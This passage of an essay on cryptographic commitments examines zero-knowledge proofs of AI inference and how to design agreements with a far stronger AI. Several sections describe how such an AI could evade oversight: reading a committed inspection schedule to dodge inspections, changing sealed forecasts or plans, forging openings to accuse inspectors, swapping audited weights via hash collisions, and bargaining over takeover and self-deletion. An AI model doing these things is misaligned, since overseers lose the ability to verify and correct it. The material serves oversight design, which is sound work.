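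A hypothetical device could win this game every time. Each half would output a random-looking bit, so nobody could use it to send a message, yet the two outputs would always satisfy x ⊕ y = ab. Quantum mechanics does not permit such a device, but physicists would still call it "non-signalling", a term for any behaviour that transmits no information, whether or not quantum mechanics allows it. Two agents sharing one device per position could open the commitment to either bit. The first agent would enter a and send Bob the output x, and the second would later enter the bit it wanted to open and send y.

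Fehr and Fillinger proved that non-signalling agents can break every single-round, two-agent scheme that is perfectly or almost perfectly hiding. To break a perfectly hiding scheme like the one above, the agents behave exactly as honest agents would have if they had committed to the bit that Bob now asks for. Perfect hiding means that the first agent's reply has the same distribution for both bits. The second agent's string has the same distribution for every a. This behaviour therefore transmits nothing in either direction, so it is non-signalling.

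A third agent solves the problem if Bob keeps all three apart and requires the third to send the same opening as the second. Suppose he asked the second agent to open to 0 and the third to open to 1. If both succeeded, their strings would differ by a, which neither had received. That would transmit a from the first agent to the other two, so it can happen only by luck, with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since neither agent can tell what Bob asked the other, they can't do better when he asks both for the same bit.

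Fehr and Fillinger concede that protection against non-signalling attacks may be overkill in practice, because a scheme that resists quantum attacks is a safe bet. To use a non-signalling attack, an AI would have to show that quantum mechanics is wrong and then build a device that exploits the error. This is a much stronger barrier than any hardness assumption, which a clever idea alone could overturn.

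### Why quantum messages are not enough

In their 1984 paper on quantum cryptography, Bennett and Brassard described the first quantum bit commitment and showed how to break it. To commit to 0, Alice sends photons that are each polarised horizontally or vertically at random. To commit to 1, she chooses at random between the two diagonal directions. No measurement can distinguish the two mixtures, so an unbounded Bob learns nothing. Alice opens the commitment by naming the polarisation of every photon, and Bob measures them to check. If she sent a horizontal photon and claims it was diagonal, he catches her half the time. If she lies this way about 50 photons, she escapes detection with probability 2⁻⁵⁰.

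But Alice does not have to choose a polarisation at all. She can prepare pairs of entangled photons in the state

(|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2 = (|DD⟩ + |AA⟩)/√2

where H and V are horizontal and vertical, and D and A are the two diagonals. The two sides of the equation describe the same state. She keeps one photon of each pair and sends Bob the other. If she later wants to open to 0, she measures her photons horizontally and vertically, and each result tells her what Bob will find. If she wants 1, she measures diagonally. Bob's check never fails.

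Mayers, and Lo and Chau, showed in the 1990s that an attack like this works against every quantum commitment scheme. *A short impossibility proof of quantum bit commitment* (Chiribella, D'Ariano and colleagues, 2013) summarises the argument. Wherever Alice is supposed to make a random choice or a measurement, she instead keeps all the possibilities in superposition in her own memory. She can then switch her commitment by acting only on what she has kept, as in Zhandry's proof. Uhlmann's theorem guarantees that such an operation exists if Bob's part looks the same for 0 and 1, and that it nearly succeeds if the two cases look only nearly the same.

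From 2000 onwards, Yuen and others argued that this proof did not cover every possible scheme. Bob might make secret choices during the commit phase. If he did, the operation would exist, but Alice would not know which one to use. However, Bob could also keep his secret choices in superposition. The scheme has to hide Alice's bit from him even if he does this, which implies that one operation works for all his choices. Chiribella and colleagues give a proof that covers any finite sequence of quantum and classical messages, including schemes that may abort, but not schemes that use the speed of light.

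### Limited memory and noisy lines

Alice's attack requires a quantum memory that preserves her half of the photons until she opens the commitment. Chiribella and colleagues accept that quantum commitments offer good practical security while storing photons this way remains difficult. Verbanis and colleagues cite proofs that commitments of any length are possible if a dishonest party's quantum memory is small or noisy. Security against a far stronger AI would therefore depend on a forecast of what memory it could build. Building a better memory takes time and equipment as well as an idea, but no known physical law prevents it.

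The limit could instead be on ordinary memory. Suppose a public source broadcasts more random bits than anyone can store, and Alice and Bob each save a small random selection. Neither knows which bits the other has kept, so the broadcast leaves them with related private data, much as Ted does. *Commitment and Oblivious Transfer in the Bounded Storage Model with Errors* (2015) defines security for commitments of this kind. The limit only has to hold during the broadcast, since nobody can go back and record what they missed. But storage is cheap. A day-long broadcast at 100 gigabits a second comes to about a petabyte, which an AI company could easily save on a few dozen large hard disks.

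A noisy line can also help. Suppose Alice sends Bob 10,000 bits over a line that flips each one with probability 10%. Bob receives about 1,000 wrong bits, give or take 30, and Alice doesn't know which. If she later lies about 500 of the bits, her opening will differ from what Bob received in about 1,400 places, and he will reject it. Bob would miss a small lie, so Alice may only use strings that differ from one another in many places. The noise also prevents Bob from working out exactly what she sent.

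*String commitment from unstructured noise* (2025) reports that researchers have mostly studied physical limits and abstract noisy channels separately, and it looks for a more general model that covers both. In either case, the noise has to affect the adversary too. An AI receiving the commitment may recover Alice's string if its detector is better than she expected, and an AI making the commitment might find a way to send a cleaner signal and so learn what Bob received.

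### Proving that a commitment is gone

Quantum messages also allow Bob to give Alice evidence that he has destroyed her commitment. Classical messages cannot do this, because Bob might have kept a copy. Hiroka and others defined commitments with this property, which they call certified everlasting hiding, in *Certified Everlasting Zero-Knowledge Proof for QMA* (2021). Only Bob's limited computing power protects the value until he deletes the commitment, after which no amount of computing power can recover it.

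*Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) shows how to add this property to any commitment that is statistically binding and computationally hiding. Suppose Alice wants to commit to the bit 1 using four photons. She stores a random bit in each photon, choosing at random between straight (horizontal or vertical) and diagonal polarisation.

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | straight | diagonal | diagonal | straight |
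| Stored bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bits in the straight photons mask her value. Here the mask is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so the masked value is 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. She sends Bob the four photons and an ordinary commitment to both the masked value and the list of polarisations. To reveal her value, she opens the ordinary commitment, and Bob measures photons 1 and 4 to remove the mask.

If Alice wants the commitment deleted instead, Bob measures all four photons diagonally and sends her the results. She checks that photons 2 and 3 gave 0 and 1. The same measurement gives random results for photons 1 and 4 and destroys the bits they held, so Bob can't recover the mask even if he breaks the ordinary commitment later. He doesn't know which photons she will check, so measuring any of them straight to save those bits would risk failing the check. With only four photons he could cheat and still pass by luck, so a real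 scheme needs many more.

This would suit the losing bidders in a sealed-bid auction, because the auctioneer could delete their bids and prove it. The impossibility theorem still holds, because an unbounded Bob can read the bit before the deletion.

If Bob is a far stronger AI, he may refuse to delete the commitment, or he may already have broken the ordinary commitment. If he has broken it, he knows which photons are straight. He can then measure those straight and the others diagonally, learn Alice's value, and still send her a certificate that passes every check. The certificate protects her if a way to break the commitment is discovered later, but not if Bob already has one and has kept it secret. Bob also needs a quantum memory good enough to keep the photons intact until Alice decides.

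### Commitments made from a shared quantum state

Every computational property discussed so far depends on an unproven assumption, at least that one-way functions exist. Morimae, Nehoran and Yamakawa (2023) removed the assumption in *Unconditionally Secure Commitments with Quantum Auxiliary Inputs* by giving both parties copies of a special quantum state. Qian (2023) independently found the same result in *Unconditionally secure quantum commitments with preprocessing*. The commitment is statistically binding and computationally hiding. An unbounded Bob can still break the hiding, but the proof that no efficient Bob can do so would hold even if P equalled NP.

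The idea resembles Naor's scheme. Take a function H that turns n-bit inputs into 2n-bit outputs in a completely patternless way. The parties receive copies of two states. Leaving out the scaling factors, they are

|ψ₀⟩ = Σ |H(x)⟩|x⟩ and |ψ₁⟩ = Σ |y⟩|y⟩

where x runs over all inputs and y over all 2n-bit strings. To commit to a bit, Alice sends the first half of the corresponding state. To open, she sends the second half, and Bob compares the result with his own copy. The comparison accepts even a completely wrong state half the time, so they repeat the whole procedure many times in parallel.

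For Bob, the first half of |ψ₀⟩ is a random output of H, and the first half of |ψ₁⟩ is a random string. Only about one string in 2ⁿ is an output of H, so the two are very different, which binds Alice. But Bob needs to know H to recognise an output, and H has 2ⁿ unrelated outputs. No efficient program can hold more than a tiny part of these outputs, even with stored quantum data.

However, preparing the state takes an enormous amount of computation. In Qian's construction, the hiding holds against quantum circuits with up to 2^λ operations, but preparing the state takes about 2^(5λ). To be safe from a Bob who can perform 2⁴⁰ operations (about a trillion), somebody would first have to perform about 2²⁰⁰. Because the honest parties need far more computing power than the adversary, the construction doesn't help against a far stronger AI.

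Qian suggests using physics to limit what the adversary can compute. If the protocol has a short deadline, a cheating party can use only the matter that light can reach in that time, and packing too much information into that space would create a black hole. Qian leaves the details to future work. To protect a long-lived secret, Bob would also have to delete the commitment, because otherwise he could keep it and go on computing after the deadline.

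Ted's help removes this drawback. He draws a secret key k, which selects an easily calculated function H, and gives Alice and Bob copies of the resulting quantum states. Morimae and colleagues prove that the commitment is then both statistically hiding and statistically binding, provided that Bob gets only a limited number of copies. This works because a few copies reveal only a little about the key. A published classical string could not achieve it, because anyone can read the whole string.

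The attack by Mayers, Lo and Chau fails here because Alice would have to apply her operation to everything Bob does not hold, including the record of k, which only Ted has.

This scheme also requires less trust in Ted than the one with the line and the point, where a leak to either side breaks the commitment. An unbounded Bob can still read the commitment if Ted tells him the key, but telling Alice the key does not let her change her value, because binding depends on how few outputs H has and not on her ignorance of H. An AI committer would therefore gain nothing by stealing Ted's key. To cheat, it would have to make Ted hand out the wrong states, and Bob has no simple way to check the copies he receives.

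## What does the choice mean for proofs about a hidden AI model?

Alice can also prove something about a committed value without opening it, by using a zero-knowledge proof. For example, a company could commit to the weights of its AI model (the numbers the model learned in training), keep them secret, and prove that a particular answer came from them. The proof must be sound, meaning that Alice, the prover, cannot convince Bob, the verifier, of a false statement. It must also be zero-knowledge, meaning that Bob learns nothing except that the statement is true. The proof uses commitments internally, and whether they are perfectly binding or perfectly hiding determines which party must be assumed to have limited computing power.

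### One round of graph colouring

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson built a zero-knowledge proof from a colouring puzzle. A small example is a square with corners A, B, C and D and a diagonal from A to C, which makes five links. Alice knows a way to colour the corners with three colours so that no link joins two corners of the same colour. In her colouring, A is red, B and D are green, and C is blue. She wants to convince Bob that such a colouring exists without revealing hers.

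1. Alice shuffles the three colours at random. Say red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green. A is now blue, B red, C green and D red.
2. She commits to each corner's new colour separately and sends Bob the four commitments.
3. Bob picks a link at random, say B to C.
4. Alice opens those two commitments. Bob sees red and green, which differ, so he accepts the round.

Because of the shuffle, Bob sees two different colours chosen at random, which he could have picked himself. Alice reshuffles and makes new commitments every round, so he can't work out the colouring by combining rounds.

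Adding the other diagonal, from B to D, joins every corner to every other. With only three colours, at least one of the six links must then join two corners of the same colour. If the commitments are perfectly binding, Alice has to settle on her colours before Bob picks a link, so he catches her with probability at least 1/6 in each round. Her chance of going uncaught for 191 rounds is below 2⁻⁵⁰, however much computing power she has.

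With Pedersen commitments, if Alice knows the discrete logarithm of h, she can wait for Bob's choice, then open the two corners to different colours and pass every round. With ElGamal commitments, she can't do this, but an unbounded Bob can read all four colours in the first round.

| | Perfectly binding commitments | Perfectly hiding commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Strict name | Zero-knowledge proof | Zero-knowledge argument |
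| Unbounded prover | Cannot prove a false statement, except with a tiny chance | Can prove anything |
| Unbounded verifier | Can learn the secret | Learns nothing |

People often call both kinds "proofs", but Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan (2006), in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP from Any One-Way Function*, distinguish proofs from arguments. A reason they give to prefer arguments is that a prover has to cheat during the conversation, while a verifier can attack the transcript years later. The same reason favoured perfect hiding in elections.

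The puzzle matters because any statement whose evidence is quick to check can be translated into a question about colouring a graph. Such statements form a class called NP, which includes "Some weights with this hash turn this prompt into this answer". The graph for that statement would be enormous, so real systems use other methods.

### Why not both at once?

Some statements have proofs that protect both sides unconditionally. One example is the statement that two graphs are isomorphic, for which instance-dependent commitments exist. But Fortnow, and Aiello and Håstad, showed around 1990 that such proofs are possible only for a restricted class of problems, in which an unbounded prover can convince an ordinary verifier of the correct answer in two messages, whether it is yes or no.

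Colouring meets the first condition because the prover can send the colouring. The second would require a two-message proof that a large graph has no valid colouring, and nobody knows what such a proof could contain. If one existed for every graph, a hierarchy of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be infinite would collapse. Nguyen and colleagues therefore conclude that at most one of the two guarantees can be statistical for all of NP. This result is weaker than the impossibility theorem for commitments because it relies on the unproven belief that the hierarchy is infinite.

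### The commitment outside the proof

The provider of a hidden model also publishes a commitment to the model's weights, outside and before any proof, and every later proof refers to it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a model to decide claims. An auditor tests the committed model for accuracy. Customers then receive, with each decision, a proof that it came from the model the auditor tested.

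A sound proof cannot make up for a weak outer commitment. Suppose the company has published a 32-byte hash of the weights and uses a proof that is sound even against an unbounded prover. An unbounded company can search for other weights that have the same hash and make the model reject Bob's claim. It can then prove the statement "some weights with this hash give this decision" without cheating, because the statement is true. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof cannot keep the weights secret if the outer commitment is perfectly binding, because an unbounded Bob can recover them from the commitment.

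### Two systems from November 2026

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It is meant for users who cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the output. Anthropic also suggests that proofs of inference could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a second system from the same month.

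Both systems work in roughly the same way. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups its work. The provider therefore replaces the model with an integer version that gives the same result every time. The provider then encodes the weights as a longer list using a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code that makes any two different sets of weights produce lists that differ in many places. Next it hashes the pieces of the list, hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root of a "Merkle tree", which depends on the whole list.

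To prove an answer, the provider commits in the same way to the intermediate numbers of the calculation. It then opens a random sample of positions, and the verifier checks that they are consistent. The code makes a false calculation wrong in many places, so a small sample is enough to detect it.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
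| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Default coverage of one proof | One token (a word or part of a word) | The whole reply |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Proving compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the work | 41 to 50 times the time |

The last row does not show that Sable is more efficient, because the baselines differ. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead relative to a fast floating-point server, while Solberg compares Sable with Sable's own integer version of the model. The integer version also loses some accuracy. Its most likely next token matches the original model's at only 86% of positions on one standard text collection. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request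 costs about 6.4 cents.

FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve only a limited number of requests. Solberg reports a maximum of 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The line in the trusted initializer's scheme shows how such a limit can arise. One point on the line reveals nothing about its slope, but a second point is enough to calculate it. A Reed–Solomon code uses a curve instead of a line. Mixing in more random numbers makes it safe to reveal more points, but never an unlimited number. The provider could make a fresh commitment in another 39 minutes, but would then have to show that it contained the same weights.

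Sable's commitment is a plain Merkle root with no secret random number, so anyone with an open model's weights can recompute it. Each proof reveals some numbers calculated from the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. Solberg therefore intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

Both systems stop being binding if someone can find collisions in their hash functions, BLAKE2b for FlashProve and BLAKE3 for Sable. Sable also uses a hash, in place of Bob, to choose which positions the provider must open. This lets anyone check the proof later without having taken part, but it also lets the provider try different commitments in private until the hash gives positions that suit it.

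In the colouring puzzle, when Bob picks the links, a cheat with a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of surviving gets one try per conversation. If a hash of her commitments picked them, she could try about 2⁵⁰ sets of commitments on her own computer and send Bob the one that worked. Sable needs this chance to be much smaller, and Solberg calculates it as 2⁻¹⁰³, treating the hash function as a random table. Forging a proof by trial and error would take about 2¹⁰³ hashes. That is 33 million times fewer than a collision search would take, but still far more than any real computer could do.

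An unbounded provider could do either, so neither system is unconditionally sound. FlashProve's hiding could be unconditional only if its commitments included enough randomness and its hash function behaved like a random table. Even then, the hiding would last for only a limited number of uses of each commitment.

FlashProve's designers have proved its soundness and zero knowledge in the proof-checking language Lean. But Pogorelec notes that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. The program that generates FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified.

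### Two terabytes or 32 bytes

Llama 4 Maverick's weights take up about 200 GB in the 4-bit version that FlashProve used, but the commitment to them is only 6.5 MB, so many different sets of weights must share a commitment. A perfectly binding commitment must be at least as long as the data it commits to. For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, that means at least two terabytes, compared with 32 bytes for a hash.

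Two terabytes is the worst case, in which the parameters could have any values. If everyone agreed on a format that compressed trained weights by a third, 1.3 terabytes would be enough.

Either would fit on an ordinary hard disk, so storage is not the main obstacle. The provider could encrypt the weights with a short key, give Bob the encrypted file and commit to the key with Naor's scheme, which would be statistically binding. But Bob would then have an encrypted copy of the whole model, and could read it if anyone ever broke the cipher. A 32-byte hash can reveal at most 256 bits of information about the weights, even to an unbounded Bob.

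Perfect binding would also make proofs less convenient to check. Bob can check an answer against a short commitment in about 20 seconds without handling anything as large as the model, but with a perfectly binding commitment, he or someone he trusts would have to store a file that large. If he kept only a hash of the file to save space, binding would be computational again. Practical systems for large models therefore use computational binding.

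When the weights are public, Bob can avoid the problem by running the model himself. Sable's integer arithmetic is exact, so he can compare the provider's answer with his own. This takes a fortieth to a fiftieth of the time needed to make a proof. He needs suitable hardware, but no commitment or hardness assumption. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design for monitoring how developers use their computers. The design would check random samples of recorded work in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative backup in case they mature.

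### If the prover is a strong AI

To exploit computational binding, a dishonest provider needs a harmless model for the auditor and a harmful one for the customers, both with the same hash. Flipping the last bit of a 16-bit parameter usually makes hardly any difference to a model, so with 128 such bits, the provider can make 2¹²⁸ nearly identical versions of each model. If it hashes them all, it has about a 63% chance of finding a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash.

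No computer can calculate that many hashes, so an AI would need a better algorithm. How much better depends on who made the commitment. If the AI prepares both models before anyone publishes a hash, it can use any two models that have the same hash. If human engineers hash the weights first and the AI later wants to replace them, it has to match that particular hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force. Matching a particular hash can remain impractical even after the hash function has been attacked. Researchers have produced pairs of files with the same SHA-1 hash, but nobody has published a practical way to match a given one.

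As with an unspent coin, the commitment to the weights must stay binding for as long as the provider uses it to prove answers. If someone discovered a way to break binding in the third year, the provider could change models from then on without changing the commitment.

Some designs state what they assume the prover cannot do. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a record that lets outsiders check which data went into a model. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, keeping this record slowed training by at most 19%. The design assumes that a malicious trainer cannot find hash collisions. Its fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machines. Against a strong AI, the second assumption looks much less reliable than the first, given how easily Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in ordinary software.

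*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) measures the prover's power by how many times it can try to pass the system's checks. The system checks random samples of the computation, by default 105 from each of three pools. A provider that gets half of one pool wrong passes all 105 checks on that pool with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider may retry in private, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and still gets a total risk below 2⁻⁴⁰. A large computing operation could exceed 2⁶⁴ attempts, but even with 2⁸⁰ its total chance of success would be only about 1 in 34 million.

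The choice of commitment also determines which discoveries would threaten a proof's security. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of a model and uses an elliptic curve called Pallas to commit to the numbers passed between layers. If discrete logarithms on that curve became easy to compute, a provider could change those numbers and prove false answers. The hash-based commitments in FlashProve and Sable would not be affected.

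Checks that need less computation can also depend on assumptions about how inventive the prover is. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the server commits to every intermediate value. The client follows a random path back from the output to the input and checks each step. The server's work takes milliseconds, whereas an earlier full proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took about 15 minutes. The method reveals some information about the model, and its soundness rests partly on experiments in which several natural ways of forging the intermediate values failed. Those experiments are limited evidence about an AI that could invent other ways.

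### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if nobody can break the commitment, it only fixes which weights the provider uses, and those weights may still be bad. Luck and colleagues built models that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind. The provider had seen the audit questions before committing. Without switching models, it designed its training data so that an honestly trained model would do well on those questions and badly on others.

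Luck and colleagues examined nine recent certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to this attack. They propose drawing fresh test questions only after the provider has committed. These questions must be independent of the model and its training data. If an auditor reuses questions that the provider has learned, the provider gets another chance to cheat.

A provider can also exaggerate the size of its model. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer calculates a correction and adds it to its input. If the provider sets a layer's final matrices to zero, the correction is zero and the input passes through unchanged. The provider could therefore advertise a model with 80 layers, put a small model in 20 of them and fill the other 60 with zeros.

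Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that such a model produces valid proofs. The provider runs only the small model to answer customers, but the statement it proves is true because the full 80 layers would have given the same answer. Some cryptocurrency companies nevertheless tell the public that these proofs confirm a model's size. Bob could spot the zeros at once if he saw the weights, so the attack depends on keeping them hidden. Gong and colleagues also describe a version that makes layers look wider than they are, which a search for empty layers would miss.

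Some proofs cover less of the answer than a user might expect. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that comes straight after a window of text, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Under FlashProve-Next's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response. Song can lower this threshold from 50% to 10%, but that raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work 6.6-fold.

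Finally, a proof covers only the answer it comes with. A provider that proves every answer it gives to Bob can still run a different model, with no commitment, on other computers.

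## Which property should an agreement with a far stronger AI make unconditional?

In an agreement with a far stronger AI, the property that protects people should be unconditional, and which property that is depends on who commits. People need unconditional binding when the AI seals a forecast, and unconditional hiding when they seal an inspection schedule themselves. In both cases, the AI has to rely on a problem that only needs to be hard for people.

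In *Fair Games Against an All-Powerful Adversary* (1993), Ostrovsky, Venkatesan and Yung studied a weak device that must deal with an infinitely powerful one it does not trust. The strong device can encrypt its secrets, but the weak one must hide its secrets unconditionally. They proved that any one-way function is enough for the weak device to play any game of reasonable length in which the players hold secrets. Their companion paper, *Secure commitment against a powerful adversary* (1992), bases commitments on problems that are hard on average, since a problem with only a few hard cases would not protect someone who drew an easy one. The rest of the rule, including its application to AI, is a deduction from the definitions of hiding and binding.

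### A sealed forecast

Suppose an AI forecasts in January how many of ten new power stations will be running by December, and seals the number so that the forecast does not influence the builders. As with Alice's sealed prediction, an AI that could break a Pedersen commitment would wait until December and open it to the right number. People would conclude that the AI forecasts well, and might trust it with decisions it should not make. An ElGamal commitment would prevent this.

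A statement of plans works the same way. Before a coding job, people could ask the AI to seal a list of every change it intends to make, and later compare the list with what it did. If the AI could equivocate, it could in effect write the list after doing the work.

For a longer text, the AI could encrypt it and commit to the 128-bit key with Naor's scheme, as a provider could do with a model's weights. People would supply the random string, if necessary by tossing a coin 384 times, so that the AI could not predict it or tamper with it. An encrypted statement of 1,000 characters and the commitment to its key would take up about 7 kilobytes, or five printed pages. Together they would bind even an unbounded AI, unless the random string happened to be a bad one.

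### A secret inspection schedule

Suppose inspectors may examine an AI's activity logs on three days in a 30-day month. They have promised to choose the days in advance, so that they cannot pick them after seeing what the AI is doing. They number the 4,060 possible schedules, commit to the number of their choice, and open the commitment at the end of the month.

If the AI misbehaves on ten days without knowing the schedule, it has a 28% chance of avoiding all three inspections, but if it can read the schedule from the commitment, it can avoid them every time. The inspectors should therefore use a perfectly hiding scheme such as Pedersen's. The AI then relies on the inspectors being unable to compute discrete logarithms, which would let them switch to another schedule.

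### Sealed offers

Both sides may have something to hide. *Agenda*, an essay on trading with misaligned AIs (those whose goals differ from their developers'), describes an AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world. It offers not to try if the developers agree not to delete it and to split things 80/20. The developers then reveal countermeasures the AI had not allowed for. Its actual chance is 5%, so the split changes accordingly.

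Neither side wants to reveal its information first. If the AI describes its plan, the developers can block it and then refuse to make a deal. If the developers describe their countermeasures, the AI can devise a plan that avoids them and claim it had that plan from the start. The essay suggests a "negotiation box", in which a trusted AI delegate for each side bargains in secret and then has its memory wiped.

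Commitments could solve part of this problem without a box. The developers first commit to their countermeasures with a perfectly hiding scheme, and the AI then commits to its plan with a perfectly binding one. So the AI has to fix its plan before it can learn anything about the countermeasures, and it cannot change the plan afterwards.

The order matters because if the AI went first with an ElGamal commitment, the developers could copy its second number and send it back as their own Pedersen commitment. Once the AI had opened its commitment, they could open the copy, just as the rival bidder did with Alice's bid. The developers have nothing to copy if they go first.

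### Always binding, or always hiding?

A designer might prefer a simpler policy that makes the same property unconditional every time. To compare the options using invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI can secretly break the hard problem behind a scheme, and a 2% chance that people can.

| Policy | The AI's forecast | People's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by who commits | 2%: people can read it early | 2%: people can change it |
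| Always unconditional binding | 2%: people can read it early | 20%: the AI can read it |
| Always unconditional hiding | 20%: the AI can change it | 2%: people can change it |

The best argument for always choosing unconditional binding is that an agreement is worthless if somebody can change its terms later. The change would leave no trace in the commitment and could harm outsiders who relied on the record. Unconditional binding also prevents disputes about openings, because nobody can open the commitment to different terms.

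The parties to an agreement usually both know its terms, so they can publish them widely instead of using a cryptographic commitment. They need a commitment only for a value that one side must keep secret for a time, and that value may be useless once the other side has read it. For example, an inspection schedule does not help if the AI knows the dates, even if nobody can change them.

A far stronger AI may already have found an attack on binding and kept it secret, so the designer may not know even roughly what it can do when it opens the commitment. The usual argument for always choosing unconditional hiding assumes that the designer does know this. The argument is that a leak is permanent, while binding only has to last until the opening.

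A better argument for hiding is that the AI might otherwise refuse to take part. Suppose it seals a confession that it has been sabotaging its work, to be opened only if it gets a deal. If the talks fail and the commitment is perfectly binding, the company can keep the file and read it once somebody breaks the encryption. An AI that foresees this may not seal a confession. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) makes the related argument that negotiating is riskier for the AI because people may learn its private information, while the AI by default forgets the talks.

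At present, though, unconditional hiding would not protect such an AI much better. The company runs the AI on its own computers, so it can record the random number when the AI generates it and then read even a perfectly hiding commitment. Unconditional hiding would matter more to an AI that had its own hardware.

### If people have strong AIs too

*Fair Games* assumes that the weak side stays weak. But people might use another strong AI to read the forecast early, or to find a second opening for the inspection schedule. The 2% in the table would then rise towards 20%, and choosing the property according to who commits would only ensure that the AI bore the risk, without making failures less likely.

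The AI would then have good reason to want unconditional protection too. The impossibility theorem rules this out for two parties on their own, although a trusted helper or separated agents could provide it. Otherwise, the AI can ask for schemes that rely on two hard problems. People lose nothing by letting it choose the problems, because the problems protect only the AI and it is the better judge of how hard they are. People only have to check that their own protection is unconditional.

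People should also be careful about treating an ally's strength as their own. The ally might secretly cooperate with the other AI, or be unavailable when they need it. They are still protected in either case if they chose between perfect binding and perfect hiding according to which party commits.

### Outsiders and public values

A commitment that protects people from the AI may not protect them from everyone else. If the AI's sealed statement lists flaws in widely used software, a criminal with another strong AI might break the encryption and exploit the flaws. People could lower this risk by keeping copies of the five printed pages in several safes instead of publishing them. The criminal would then have to steal a copy, and the AI could not quietly replace them all.

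The AI may also have chosen the public values, but knowing the discrete logarithm of h does not help it change its own ElGamal commitments or read people's Pedersen commitments. People only have to use a standard group and check the numbers the AI sends, as Alice checked Bob's h. They should not accept a dual-mode key from the AI, because they could not tell whether it made commitments perfectly binding or perfectly hiding.

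### A forged opening

Perfect hiding exposes people to a different attack. An AI that can compute discrete logarithms can forge an opening of a Pedersen commitment that people made, then accuse them of lying about the value they committed to.

Researchers have studied a similar problem in digital signatures. Suppose a message carries a valid signature in Alice's name, but she denies signing it. She may be lying, or somebody with unexpectedly large computing power may have forged the signature. With an ordinary signature scheme, a judge cannot tell which.

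*On the Existence of Statistically Hiding Bit Commitment Schemes and Fail-Stop Signatures* (Damgård, Pedersen and Pfitzmann, 1997) shows how commitments can settle the matter. In a fail-stop signature scheme, many secret keys match Alice's public key, and even an unbounded forger cannot tell which one she has. A forged signature will therefore almost certainly differ from the one she would have made, and she can use the difference to prove the forgery.

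One of their constructions works as follows for a message of one bit:

1. Alice makes two lists of commitments to random bits, one list for signing 0 and the other for signing 1. Suppose each list has 100 commitments. All 200 together form her public key.
2. To sign 0, she opens every commitment in the first list.
3. A forger who wants her signature on 1 has to open every commitment in the second list. An unbounded forger can open each one to either bit, but does not know which bit Alice put there.
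4. If the forger gets even one bit wrong, Alice shows her own opening of that commitment. The two openings contradict each other, which proves that somebody has broken binding.

If the commitments are perfectly hiding, the forger guesses all 100 bits correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Alice cannot disown a signature she made unless she can break binding herself.

The inspectors do not need the lists, because anyone who falsely accuses them has to name a different schedule. Suppose they sealed schedule 3 in the group of eleven numbers, using r = 5, and published the Pedersen commitment 12. The AI computes that the discrete logarithm of h is 7, then announces that the inspectors sealed schedule 9, with r = 1, and so came on the wrong days. The inspectors reply with their own opening. Anyone can now put the two openings into the formula for a, get 7, and check that 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 8,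 which is h. In a group of realistic size, this would prove that somebody knew a number that was supposed to be infeasible to find.

A "proof of forgery" would show that somebody had broken the scheme, but not who. Damgård and colleagues acknowledge that a signer who breaks the assumption behind the scheme can also produce one. If the inspectors are much weaker than the AI, the AI is the more likely culprit, but this inference fails if they have a strong AI of their own.

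The evidence also depends on how the parties chose h. If the AI chose it, the AI may have known a from the beginning, so two openings would not show that discrete logarithms had become easy to compute. Generating h by hashing a public phrase avoids this ambiguity. In the signature scheme, the signer generates her keys through a protocol with a centre that the recipients trust, because if she generated them alone, she could prepare a false proof of forgery in advance. She remains protected even if the centre cheats and has unlimited computing power.

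The agreement should say what happens when two conflicting openings of the same commitment appear. The natural rule is that the commitment becomes void and everybody stops using the scheme. The AI then cannot get its false schedule accepted, but it can still destroy the inspectors' proof that they chose their dates in advance. If a void commitment also cancelled future inspections, the AI would have a good reason to forge an opening.

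If the inspectors use a hash-based scheme instead, two openings reveal a collision in the hash function. *Proof-of-forgery for hash-based signatures* (2019) proposes using such collisions as an alarm, because they are convincing evidence that the function is vulnerable. Everyone else who relies on it would benefit from the warning. *Future-Proofing Authentication Against Insecure Bootstrapping for 5G Networks* (2025) applies fail-stop signatures to mobile networks, where the concern is a forger with a quantum computer.

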